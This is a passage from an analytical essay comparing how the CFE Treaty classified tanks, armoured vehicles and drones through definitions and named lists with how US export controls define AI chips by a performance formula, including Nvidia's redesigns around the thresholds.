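The main change was that a state applying to join had to designate its existing types of equipment in its request, along with the ceilings it proposed for itself. The parties would start negotiating the terms in the Joint Consultative Group within 21 days of hearing about the request, and decide by consensus. Slovenia, for example, had M-84 tanks, a Yugoslav derivative of the T-72 that does not appear on the 1990 list. If Slovenia had applied, the parties would have discussed how to classify the M-84 in the same negotiation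 as the number of tanks Slovenia could keep. Existing parties handled the listing of a model as a technical matter, separately from the ceilings.

The agreement never came into force, so no state joined this way. It also does not reprint the lists, so it does not show which models the parties had added since 1990.

### New models in practice

The best evidence of how states treated new models comes from the annual data exchange. By 15 December each year, every party reported what it would hold on 1 January. *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2016) gives Britain's figures for each model from 2009 to 2016.

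Several models that counted against Britain's limits are missing from the 1990 lists, including the Stormer, Viking, Mastiff and Warthog armoured combat vehicles and the Typhoon combat aircraft. The Warthog entered service in 2011, and Britain declared 58 on 1 January 2012. It declared 39 Typhoons in 2009 and 108 in 2016.

Britain, then, counted new types within a year or so of introducing them. Its figures are good evidence that one conscientious party declared its new equipment. They do not show whether the Joint Consultative Group had listed the types by then, because an owner could report a Warthog under its own name without waiting for anyone else's consent. One would need the Group's own decisions to establish how quickly the parties updated the lists.

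The same problem arises with individual tanks. The 1990 list has an entry for "Challenger", which then meant the tank now called Challenger 1. Its successor, Challenger 2, entered service in 1998 and shares few parts with it. Britain could plausibly have announced Challenger 2 as a new version of a listed type or as a new type, and it would count as a tank either way. The UK Ministry of Defence lists the two tanks separately, with 246 Challenger 2s and one Challenger 1 in 2016, which is consistent with both possibilities.

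The same question applies to Russia's T-90, which began as an improved T-72 called the T-72BU. Russia adopted it under its new name in 1992. The British publication gives only totals for other countries, and Russia stopped supplying its regular data in December 2007, so these figures do not show whether or when the parties added the T-90 to the list.

The evidence is better for the Centauro, a wheeled Italian vehicle that the negotiators had agreed in advance to treat as a tank. Its 105-millimetre gun would otherwise have made it a heavy armament combat vehicle. The Italian army had been using the Centauro for several years when the 1999 agreement gave Italy a ceiling of zero for heavy armament combat vehicles, so Italy was presumably counting it as a tank.

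Old models were slow to come off the Protocol's lists. Section IV requires a state to give notice when equipment enters service but not when the last example leaves, so it doesn't prompt the parties to delete a name. There was some reason to keep the old names, since Britain was still declaring six Chieftain and Centurion tanks in 2016. It described them as obsolete equipment that served as training aids, museum pieces and "gate guardians" (vehicles on display at the entrance to a base).

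Whether a new machine was a new type or a version of an old one hardly mattered for tanks, but it could affect whether a helicopter counted toward the treaty's limits. The British Lynx is on the 1990 list of multi-purpose attack helicopters, which count, and not on the list of combat support helicopters, which do not. In January 2016 Britain declared its 16 Wildcats, a development of the Lynx, as combat support helicopters. If the Wildcat was a version of the Lynx, the type rule would have put it with the attack helicopters, at least until Britain had gone through the treaty's procedure for changing its category. If it was a new type, its category depended on whether it was equipped for guided weapons. The Ministry gives no reason for its choice. Britain had little to gain from it, since it declared only 120 attack helicopters that year and the 1999 agreement would have allowed it 350.

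## Which models were disputed, and how the disputes ended

The largest dispute over a single model was about the MT-LB, a low, lightly armoured tracked vehicle that could tow a gun or carry infantry. The Soviet Union had 10,200 of them and wanted none to count towards the treaty's limits.

### A tractor with seats for infantry

According to the State Department's analysis on FAS's site, Eastern European armies used the MT-LB as a troop carrier, as did Soviet units in the far north, where it coped better with snow and ice. But the Soviet army used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns, and Soviet negotiators insisted that the vehicle stay off the lists and outside the treaty.

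Inspectors would have had trouble telling the tractors from the troop carriers, because they were the same vehicle with the same seats. If NATO had accepted the Soviet demand, the Soviet army could have unhitched the guns and put infantry in all 10,200 vehicles without breaking any limit.

The Soviet side then proposed altering the tractors, and NATO's members agreed. The parties wrote the procedure into a footnote to the list of personnel carriers, which is in the Protocol's text on FAS's site. The owner had to remove the squad's seats on the left-hand side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. An MT-LB altered this way became a look-alike, the "MT-LB-AT". Every other MT-LB counted as a personnel carrier, apart from the command posts and other special versions on the look-alike list. From then on, the classification depended on whether a squad could sit in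 the vehicle, not on how an army used it, and an inspector could check that by looking inside.

When it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union reported that only 1,300 of its MT-LBs were unmodified. The other 8,900 did not count towards the limits on armoured combat vehicles. They equalled almost 30 per cent of the 30,000 that the Eastern group could keep, and about 45 per cent of the 20,000 that any one state could hold. Soviet forces had long been far above the limit for one state, so counting the 8,900 would probably have meant destroying thousands more vehicles.

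The footnote gave owners until 40 months after the treaty's entry into force to do the work, yet the Soviet Union reported 8,900 vehicles as already modified on the day of signing. At six welds per vehicle, that would have required more than 53,000 welds. The Soviet army may have started early, or many of its tractors may already have had fixed racks and no squad seats. The State Department does not explain the early date, and it had only the Soviet Union's own report as evidence for the number, because inspections began two years later.

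The modification was also easy to undo, since a workshop could cut out the racks and put the seats back. An army could modify its MT-LBs anywhere, not just at the sites where states destroyed equipment under inspection, so the other parties apparently had no special right to watch the work. The rules were much stricter for the old training aircraft that states could remove from the count. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, the owner had to send the other parties a diagram of its weapon systems and a list of the parts it would remove. The owner could not then refuse to let inspectors check the certified aircraft.

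The State Department defended the compromise by arguing that the racks took away the MT-LB's room for troops as effectively as the changes NATO armies had made to many of their own exempt look-alikes. The comparison of methods is fair, but it leaves out the number of vehicles involved. The better argument is that the MT-LB now counted by default. Any MT-LB that got its seats back would count again, whereas under the original Soviet demand it would have stayed outside the treaty even with a full squad on board.

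### An anti-tank gun and an Italian armoured car

The parties also disagreed about a Soviet anti-tank gun, probably the one that many of these tractors towed. The gun's calibre was exactly 100 millimetres, the threshold for artillery. Its crew normally aimed it straight at a tank but could also use it for indirect fire, against targets out of sight. The State Department explains, in the analysis sent to the Senate with the White House transmittal, that the parties left the gun off the artillery list because it was "relatively inaccurate" when fired indirectly.

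The State Department calls this gun the T-10, which is almost certainly a mistake for the T-12. The Soviet T-10 was a heavy tank with a 122-millimetre gun, while the T-12 was a towed 100-millimetre anti-tank gun. Neither name appears in the Protocol's lists.

Accuracy was an awkward reason for an exemption, because the treaty gives no figure for it and states reported only each gun's calibre. The artillery list includes the BS-3, an older Soviet 100-millimetre gun also used against tanks. The BS-3 may have been better at indirect fire, but nobody could have established that from the data the parties exchanged.

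The treaty's text also doesn't mention the exemption for the T-12. A footnote records what the parties agreed about the MT-LB, but an official who had only the text would find nothing about the T-12 and might reasonably think that somebody had forgotten it. The closest thing to an explanation is Article II's sentence about "future" direct-fire guns, which count as artillery if they are also "effective" in indirect fire. According to the State Department, the parties wanted to stop states from getting round the limits with new guns of this kind. The sentence didn't cover the T-12 itself, which already existed. It is less clear what would have happened if an army had improved the T-12's indirect fire.

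The parties dealt with the Italian Centauro in the opposite way, through a sentence in the tank definition that covers new wheeled vehicles without naming it. Unlike a footnote on the Centauro, this general wording also covered any similar vehicle that France or the Soviet Union might build later. It did not apply to vehicles already in service, so the French AMX-10RC, which has wheels and a 105-millimetre gun, stayed on the list of heavy armament combat vehicles.

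This dispute seems to have ended for good. Italy's zero ceiling for heavy armament combat vehicles suggests that it was counting the Centauro as a tank by 1999. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) later certified Italy as complying with the treaty. The United States could hardly have certified this if Italy had left several hundred armoured vehicles with tank guns out of its data, although it also had little reason to look hard at an ally.

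### Tanks that belonged to the navy

In the months after the signing, the Soviet Union claimed that some of its tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery did not count towards the treaty's limits because they belonged to its naval infantry, coastal defence units or Strategic Rocket Forces. All parties accepted that a T-72 in a coastal defence unit was a tank, but they disagreed about whether the limits depended on which branch of the armed forces held it. The other parties thought the branch made no difference, and the State Department told the Senate that tanks held by naval units were "in service" like any others.

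The Soviet Union settled the matter on 14 June 1991 with a legally binding statement about this equipment, separate from the treaty. The other 21 signatories accepted it the same day and agreed to move towards ratification. The Soviet Union had promised to reduce its holdings by 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, according to Boese's article *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue* for the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit. Russia and Ukraine inherited the promise. Russia had made more than half of these reductions by mid-1998, but the State Department reported in 2011 that Ukraine still had not completed its part.

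The other parties could press the Soviet Union over this because they had not yet ratified the treaty, and they had much less leverage once it was in force.

### Ambulances, scout vehicles and missing look-alikes

Most of what is publicly known about later disputes comes from the United States. The Senate required the president to report every year on which parties were complying with the treaty. In its report for 2010, the U.S. Department of State certified 25 of the 30 parties, including the United States, as complying. It did not certify Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia or Ukraine.

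This report is one treaty party's account of the others. The State Department says only that Russia's replies varied, generally tried to deflect American concerns, and often revived "unsubstantiated allegations" against the United States and NATO. Russia may have had serious arguments about particular vehicles, but the report does not describe them.

The report lists 22 issues under the five countries' names. Only four concern how a state classified its vehicles or declared its look-alikes, three involving Russia and one involving Armenia. The others concern equipment above the limits, troops stationed in another country without its consent, unreported transfers, incomplete reductions, obstructed inspections and Russia's suspension of the treaty.

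One of the Russian cases concerned ambulances, which states did not have to count or report. Boese, summarising an earlier American report, writes that Russia left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its data for July 1997 by marking them as ambulances.

Russia might have done so to make its excess on the flanks look smaller. These were the regions in the north and south where the treaty's limits were tighter and where Russia was over several of them. The July date suggests this motive because states reported their full holdings each winter, while the data Russia supplied in July normally covered the flanks. Removing the 180 vehicles would have had this effect only if they were on the flanks, and Boese does not say whether they were. Across Europe as a whole, they were less than one per cent of the ceiling for the Eastern group.

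An owner could also easily use the ambulance exemption without anyone's agreement. The Protocol lists look-alikes by name and requires photographs of their interiors, but it does neither for ambulances. The drafters presumably thought red cross markings and the Geneva Convention were sufficient safeguards.

In another case, the State Department accused Russia of reporting some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later omitting them. The 2011 report does not name the model, but it was probably the BRM-1K. In a December 2008 cable (Scoop's *Cablegate*, 2008), American diplomats wrote that Russia was still leaving the BRM-1K out of its data, while every other country that had the vehicle declared it as an infantry fighting vehicle. Russia had suspended the treaty by then, and the cable refers to data under the Vienna Document, a separate and less detailed exchange of military information,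 but the pattern closely fits the State Department's complaint.

The BRM-1K is the reconnaissance version of the BMP-1, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, as shown in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Enumerations for use with IEEE 1278.1*, a catalogue of equipment codes for military simulations. It carries a small scouting team and a 73-millimetre gun, and it fits the treaty's definitions badly:

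| Category | What the definition requires | The BRM-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry fighting vehicle | Designed primarily to carry an infantry squad | Carries scouts and their equipment |
| Look-alike | No gun of 20 mm or more | Has a 73 mm gun |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | Gun of at least 75 mm | Falls short by 2 mm |

Russia therefore had a reasonable argument that the BRM-1K was not an infantry fighting vehicle. Its argument for calling the vehicle a look-alike was much weaker, and the Protocol's lists supported neither claim. The Protocol lists "BMP-1/BRM-1" as an infantry fighting vehicle, and the only BRM-1 on its look-alike list is the "BRM-1 KSh", apparently a command vehicle. The parties had classified the vehicle in 1990, and the purpose of a list is to settle cases that the definitions leave open. Russia seems to have reopened the question on its own.

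The remaining two complaints are about undeclared look-alikes. In its 2011 report, the State Department accuses Russia of failing to declare look-alikes but names no models. It also notes an "apparent failure" by Armenia to declare all its look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, a longer relative of the MT-LB that armies use mainly for command and artillery fire control. The Protocol has no entry for the MT-LBu, although the look-alikes listed under MT-LB include fire-control vehicles built on the MT-LBu hull.

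Look-alikes did not count toward a state's limits, so leaving them out of the data did not affect how close the state was to those limits, but it did weaken verification. A state could exempt a command post on a troop carrier's chassis because the other parties knew how many it had and could look inside. If it did not declare the vehicles, the others could not easily tell whether it had put benches back in some of them.

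### What a complaining government could do

The State Department told the Senate what would happen if a party found a vehicle that its owner should have reported. The complaining government could raise the matter directly with the owner, in the Joint Consultative Group, or in any other forum. The owner then had to explain why it had not reported the vehicle, and the matter ended if the other parties accepted the explanation.

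If they did not, the Joint Consultative Group had to consider whether the owner should have reported it, but the owner had a seat in the group and could block any decision. The treaty provided no court or arbitrator, and the only further recourse mentioned in the analysis sent with the White House transmittal is a right to take "whatever action is allowed under the Treaty or international law".

This left parties with few options between talks and withdrawal. A party could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and international law allows states to suspend a treaty in response to a material breach. Few governments would take either step in a dispute over 180 vehicles marked as ambulances.

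The United States and Belarus disagreed for years about the boundaries of a "declared site", a place open to inspection. American officials argued that a site extended to its outermost natural or man-made boundaries. Belarus replied at a conference in 2006 that the host state decided where the boundaries were. Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement, and the U.S. Department of State wrote in 2011 that it had pursued the matter since the conference "without effect".

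The Joint Consultative Group also had a working group on the Protocol on Existing Types. American diplomats wrote in a cable, reproduced on Armeniapedia as *CFE/JCG*, that the working group met "briefly with little result" on 3 February 2009. The State Department says that discussion from 2007 to 2010 concentrated on Russia's suspension of the treaty and that the other longstanding issues "were not pursued". The complaints about ambulances and look-alikes stayed in the American reports, but Washington had stopped pressing them.

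Governments eventually used their stronger rights, but not because of any vehicle. When Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007, NATO's members said they would not "respond in kind at this stage", according to the Arms Control Association. By the end of November 2010, Russia had rejected 90 inspection requests. The United States waited another year before it stopped carrying out certain obligations towards Russia, including accepting Russian inspectors at its bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*. Since the United States took almost four years to respond to a complete refusal to carry out the treaty, a misclassified scout vehicle was unlikely to provoke much more than a statement in Vienna.

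### Whether an armed drone was a combat aircraft

Armed drones were harder to classify under the definitions, because no army in Europe had anything like the modern ones in 1990. The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft covers armed fixed-wing aircraft equipped to engage targets and does not mention a pilot. Read literally, it covers the Bayraktar TB2, a fixed-wing Turkish drone that drops small guided bombs. Ukraine bought TB2s in 2019, while it was still applying the treaty.

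The drafters also meant the definition to last. The State Department told the Senate that one phrase in it, "other weapons of destruction", included future weapons that do not fire projectiles. Drafters who allowed for such weapons would probably not have wanted to exempt an aircraft from the limits because its pilot was on the ground.

However, every combat aircraft on the 1990 list has a cockpit. The treaty also let states dispose of a limited number of combat aircraft by converting them into aerial target drones, which no longer counted. Their lack of weapons and their use as targets explain this better than the lack of a pilot does. The literal reading seems stronger for a drone that releases weapons and flies home than for one that crashes into its target, because the second kind is itself the weapon, much like a cruise missile.

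The American report for 2010 contains no complaint about armed drones, and the parties do not appear to have ruled on them. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms exports and imports, had a definition of combat aircraft nearly identical to the treaty's. In 2016 a group of government experts recommended explicitly adding unmanned aircraft to that definition. This could mean that the old wording did not cover drones, or that it did and some governments were not applying it that way.

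Owners also had a practical reason not to raise the question. The treaty counted each aircraft as one, whatever it could do, so a TB2 declared as a combat aircraft would have used up as much of a state's limit as an F-16.

### Definitions, lists and false reports

These disputes had different causes, and the parties were much better at settling some kinds than others.

| Case | Cause of the dispute | Outcome |
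|---|---|---|
| MT-LB | Definition: whether a gun tractor with seats is a troop carrier | Footnote, with 8,900 vehicles exempt |
| T-12 gun | Definition: how well a gun must fire indirectly to be artillery | Not on the list, so not counted |
| Centauro | Definition: whether a vehicle with wheels instead of tracks can be a tank | Counted as a tank |
| Naval and coastal forces | Which forces the limits covered | Separate agreement in June 1991 |
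| BRM-1K | List: Russia apparently did not follow an entry that other owners followed | Unsettled in December 2008 |
| Vehicles marked as ambulances | Reporting, made easier by an exemption without a list | Unsettled in 2011 |
| Undeclared look-alikes | Reporting | Unsettled in 2011 |
| Armed drones | Definition: whether a combat aircraft needs a pilot | No known decision |

The parties settled the first three disputes before they signed, when each side still wanted something from the other and could trade exemptions. The later vehicle disputes in the table have no known settlement. This probably makes the Joint Consultative Group look less effective than it was, because the American reports list problems that remained open and would leave out disagreements that diplomats resolved quietly in Vienna.

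The cases that most worried governments usually involved unreported or uncontrolled equipment rather than disputes over classification. NATO (2006) reported that the parties had carried out more than 5,000 inspections since 1990, and named equipment "unaccounted for and uncontrolled" as a continuing problem for all of them. In 1997 a Russian investigation found that Armenia had received 84 tanks, 50 armoured combat vehicles and 116 artillery pieces from Russia that neither country had reported. Nobody disputed what these weapons were, and a more precise definition of a tank would not have revealed them.

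Azerbaijan accepted the treaty's definitions and reported its weapons to the other parties under them, but it exceeded its limits. According to the December 2008 cable published by Scoop, it declared 161 more tanks and 119 more artillery pieces than the treaty allowed. It said that it could not carry out some of its obligations until the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh was resolved.

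## The case for defining AI chips by a performance formula

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022 and identifies the chips mainly by how fast they can compute. An exporter calculates a chip's score, compares it with a set of thresholds, and needs a licence to sell the chip in China if the score is too high. Unlike the CFE Treaty, the American rule has no list of named models.

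### Why the United States regulates computing performance

The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. BIS justified the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

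These uses all need a lot of computing, but so do many harmless ones. BIS's older controls applied when a seller knew it was helping a weapons programme. BIS argued that these controls had become less effective because China was breaking down the barriers between its civilian and military industries, which made it harder to tell what goods were for. An official cannot tell from an Nvidia H100 whether it will train a translation model or simulate a warhead, but anyone with the data sheet can calculate how fast it is.

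A formula also covers chips that do not exist yet. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, launched its MI325X chip in October 2024, a year after BIS last changed the thresholds. The chip's score was more than four times the main limit, so from the first day AMD needed a licence to sell it in China, without any official having to notice the chip or add it to a list.

A formula also treats all makers the same, at least on paper. The notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extend the formula to graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable chips and chips custom-made for one application, regardless of who makes them. If BIS had named only Nvidia's products, Chinese buyers could have turned to AMD until BIS updated the list.

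A neutral formula is probably also easier to propose to other governments, because a government with its own chip industry might accept a number more readily than a list of its companies' products. BIS planned to submit its chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology.

### An older preference for measurable criteria

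American officials had come to prefer measurable criteria well before they regulated AI chips. The United States has two main export-control lists. The State Department runs the one for weapons, and BIS runs the one for civilian goods with military uses. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2010) observed that many descriptions on the weapons list were general and depended partly on what a designer had intended, while the BIS list mostly used technical parameters. The department wanted a "bright line" between the two lists so that companies would know which one applied to a product.

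It drafted new criteria for tanks and other military vehicles first. A tank built after 1955 would go into a stricter tier if it had, for example, a gun of at least 120 millimetres, an automatic loader or a hybrid electric drive. Other tanks built after 1955 would go into a looser tier. An owner who fitted an older tank with reactive armour, or with a gun larger than 90 millimetres, would have to treat it as built after 1955.

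The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) completed the revision of the vehicle category. It replaced a category covering every part specifically designed or modified for a military vehicle, however trivial, with one that names the types of parts that still matter. When a company asked for an explanation of "rated class 60 or above", a load rating for military bridges, the department declined to add one. It said technical terminology was indispensable, but conceded that some readers would find it inscrutable.

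The reform is good evidence that officials found design intent hard to administer, but weaker evidence that numbers can replace it, because the new rules still use "specially designed" in many places, with a formal definition. The State Department's "positive list" also partly supports the case for naming items.

### What entry 3A090 covers

The AI chip formula is in entry 3A090 of the BIS list. It uses two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much computing a chip can do, and performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. The 2023 rule set these thresholds:

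| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips. An exporter needs a licence to send one to China or certain other countries, and under the 2023 rule officials would normally refuse a licence for China. Paragraph b covers weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large AI systems. An exporter can ship these to China without a licence if it notifies BIS first and BIS does not object within 25 days.

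A note exempts any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. A gaming chip at 4,800 or above comes under paragraph a but can use the notification procedure. So the entry is not purely a formula, because it can treat two chips with the same numbers differently if their maker sells one for games and the other for servers.

BIS has since added a paragraph for separately sold high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It kept the two numbers as the test for processors, and still used the same definition of TPP when it changed its licensing policy in January 2026.

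### Working out the numbers

BIS defines TPP as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip could theoretically perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula has a 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The figure on the data sheet is therefore usually twice the MacTOPS, and applying the formula only requires multiplying that figure by the number of bits in each input.

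Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can also perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP, 624 × 8 = 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from lowering the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. If the TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

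The H100, its successor, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia's data sheet gives 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. BIS uses the figure without this shortcut, so a reader who missed the data sheet's footnote would calculate a TPP twice the correct one.

Nvidia later made the H20 for China. The usual figure for its speed is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

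Performance density is a chip's total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of all its logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) made with modern, non-planar transistors. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres. The H100 and H20 share a die of 814 square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result under the 2023 thresholds |
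|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Paragraph a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Paragraph a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both paragraphs |

BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise have avoided the TPP threshold by buying more, smaller chips. The figure of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 on a die of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that factories can make in one piece. If a company cut that chip into three, each piece would have a TPP of 1,600 and the same density of 5.92. The three together would do the work of the original, and paragraph a.2 starts at exactly these values.

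The formula still depends on a judgement about which existing chips are too powerful to sell, and BIS evidently chose its numbers with one product in mind, the A100. The TPP threshold of 4,800 is only 4 per cent below the A100's score. The 2022 rule used the same figure and combined it with a threshold for the speed of a chip's links to other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of the A100's main links. This doesn't make the thresholds wrong, since the CFE negotiators also chose numbers that fitted the tanks they knew.

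### What companies said about the first formula

Companies complained that the 2022 formula, which multiplied trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by bit length, was hard to apply. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. Another company said that the maker of a programmable chip cannot easily calculate the chip's performance, because the chip has no built-in ability to calculate anything. BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practical guide but instead rewrote the formula as the definition of TPP above, with help from its technical advisory committee.

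So companies could calculate the objective measure in different ways during its first year. BIS fixed the definition fairly quickly, and the new one leaves much less room for disagreement.

Companies also asked which equipment the formula applied to. One worried that the chips in routers and network switches might score high enough to qualify. BIS replied that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router as a computer. It gave a similar answer about network security appliances and DNA sequencers. These answers are sensible, but they depend on what the machine is for.

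Companies objected to a catch-all clause in the 2022 rule, which also covered goods in other entries on the BIS list if they met or exceeded the performance thresholds. They said their compliance systems could not handle a product that belonged to one entry and had to meet the conditions of another, and they asked BIS to identify the entries it meant. BIS agreed and named nine. The formula still determines whether a product in one of those entries needs a licence, but companies no longer have to search the whole list.

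The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave conflicting accounts of whether the revised 3A090 still tests a chip's transfer rate, which is the speed of its links to other chips. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the rate, BIS replied that the revised entry retained the test, but the new text does not contain it. In a separate summary of the rule, BIS wrote that it had removed "interconnect bandwidth", another name for the transfer rate. The test remains in 3A991, an entry with much lower thresholds that mainly affects sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and BIS may have been referring to that entry in its reply.

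### Chips built to pass the test

The main objection to a formula is that chip designers can see from it exactly what to change to avoid the controls. Nvidia has openly redesigned chips in this way, within the rules.

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting. That was a reasonable ground for including link speed in the 2022 rule, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both link speed and TPP. Nvidia could therefore reduce whichever was the smaller sacrifice. Within about a month of the rule, it had introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Both kept the TPP of the originals.

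BIS wrote in 2023 that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. Its new rule dropped the link speed and controlled any chip that reached either of the remaining thresholds. The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so they needed a licence once link speed no longer counted. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that officials expected the new density threshold to capture them, but their TPP seems a simpler explanation. The density threshold was more important for smaller chips.

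Nvidia then designed two more products around the 2023 thresholds.

| Chip | Original product | What Nvidia reduced | Threshold it had to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Link speed, from 600 to 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H800 | H100 | Link speed, from 900 to 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | TPP, from about 5,290 to about 4,710 | TPP of 4,800 for chips not meant for data centres (2023) |
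| H20 | H100 | TPP, from 15,832 to 2,368; density, from 19.4 to 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 (2023) |

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers, and its Chinese version, the 4090D, has only about 11 per cent less computing power. The 4090D has a density of about 7.7, well above 5.92, so a data-centre chip with the same numbers would need a licence. The 4090D is exempt because Nvidia sells it for games, although a buyer can put gaming cards in a server. BIS wrote the exemption so that its thresholds would not cover more and more consumer chips as they improved. As a result, the test depends on marketing, which the maker controls.

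The H20 had to fall outside paragraph b as well as paragraph a. Its TPP is 1.3 per cent below the threshold in b.1, and its large die kept it out of b.2. BIS counts the whole area of a die, including any parts the maker has switched off, so Nvidia could take the H100's die, disable much of its computing capacity and get a low density. The same TPP on a die half the size would have given a density of about 5.8, and b.2 would have covered the chip.

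A defender of thresholds could reasonably call this compliance, even though it looks like evasion. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to get the TPP of one H100, along with the electricity, servers and links to run them. The rule was meant to keep powerful chips out of China, and by TPP the H20 is not a powerful chip. The A800 is much better evidence for the objection, because the buyer lost a third of the link speed but no computing power. A redesign seems to do more harm when the designer can satisfy the rule by giving up something the buyer doesn't need.

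A smaller gun could have taken a vehicle out of the CFE Treaty's tank category in much the same way. But new tanks took many years to develop, while Nvidia had a new version of the A100, the A800, ready in weeks. BIS took a year to change its formula in response, and Nvidia could sell the A800 in China in the meantime.

Governments have replaced computing formulas before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) changed the American measure for whole computers from millions of theoretical operations per second to weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the new formula in December 2005. BIS could rewrite the AI chip formula by itself because the control was solely American. If the formula were in a treaty, the other parties would have to agree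 to each change, including any party whose companies were selling the redesigned chip.

### What TPP leaves out

The H20 is also stronger than its TPP suggests, because TPP does not include memory. The H20 passed the rule and the H100 did not, but the H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory and the H100 only about 3,350.

Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read in about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. The calculation for each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, which the H20 can do in half a millisecond. When the H20 serves a single user, it spends almost all its time reading memory, so its faster memory lets it produce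 tokens faster than the H100.

The advantage disappears as the number of users grows, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token. In this simplified calculation, the H100 becomes the faster chip at about 45 simultaneous users and is almost seven times as fast at 300. Real systems also have to read the stored text of each conversation, which helps the chip with the faster memory. TPP is a fair measure for training and for serving many users at once, but a poor one for other ways of running a model.

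Because of the same gap, 3A090 treats the H200 and the H100 as identical. Both have a TPP of 15,832, but the H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second from its memory, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl.

American officials have started to take memory into account. In April 2025 they wrote to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20, without changing the thresholds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the review of licences for China. The bureau would now consider applications case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" (the speed of its connection to memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This relaxed the policy for chips such as the H200 and did not bring any new chip under 3A090.

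The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is a fair defence of revising a formula, but it also means that a company cannot expect today's thresholds to last for the life of a chip design.

The 2026 policy also changed who checks the numbers. The 2023 definition starts from the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, much as CFE parties relied on the owner's figure for a tank's weight. Under the 2026 policy, an applicant for case-by-case review must also have an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment, and must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. BIS gave the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples of the chips it meant. By Introl's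 figures, the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 per cent below the limit.

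## The case for naming AI chip products

A government can also control chips by listing them by name. An exporter who reads "Nvidia H200" in a rule can tell whether it covers their goods without calculating total processing performance (TPP) or die area. Naming helps customs officers even more, because they can read a label but can't measure how fast a chip computes.

Officials can also name a chip as soon as they hear of it, whereas BIS took a year to rewrite its formula after Nvidia designed the A800 around it.

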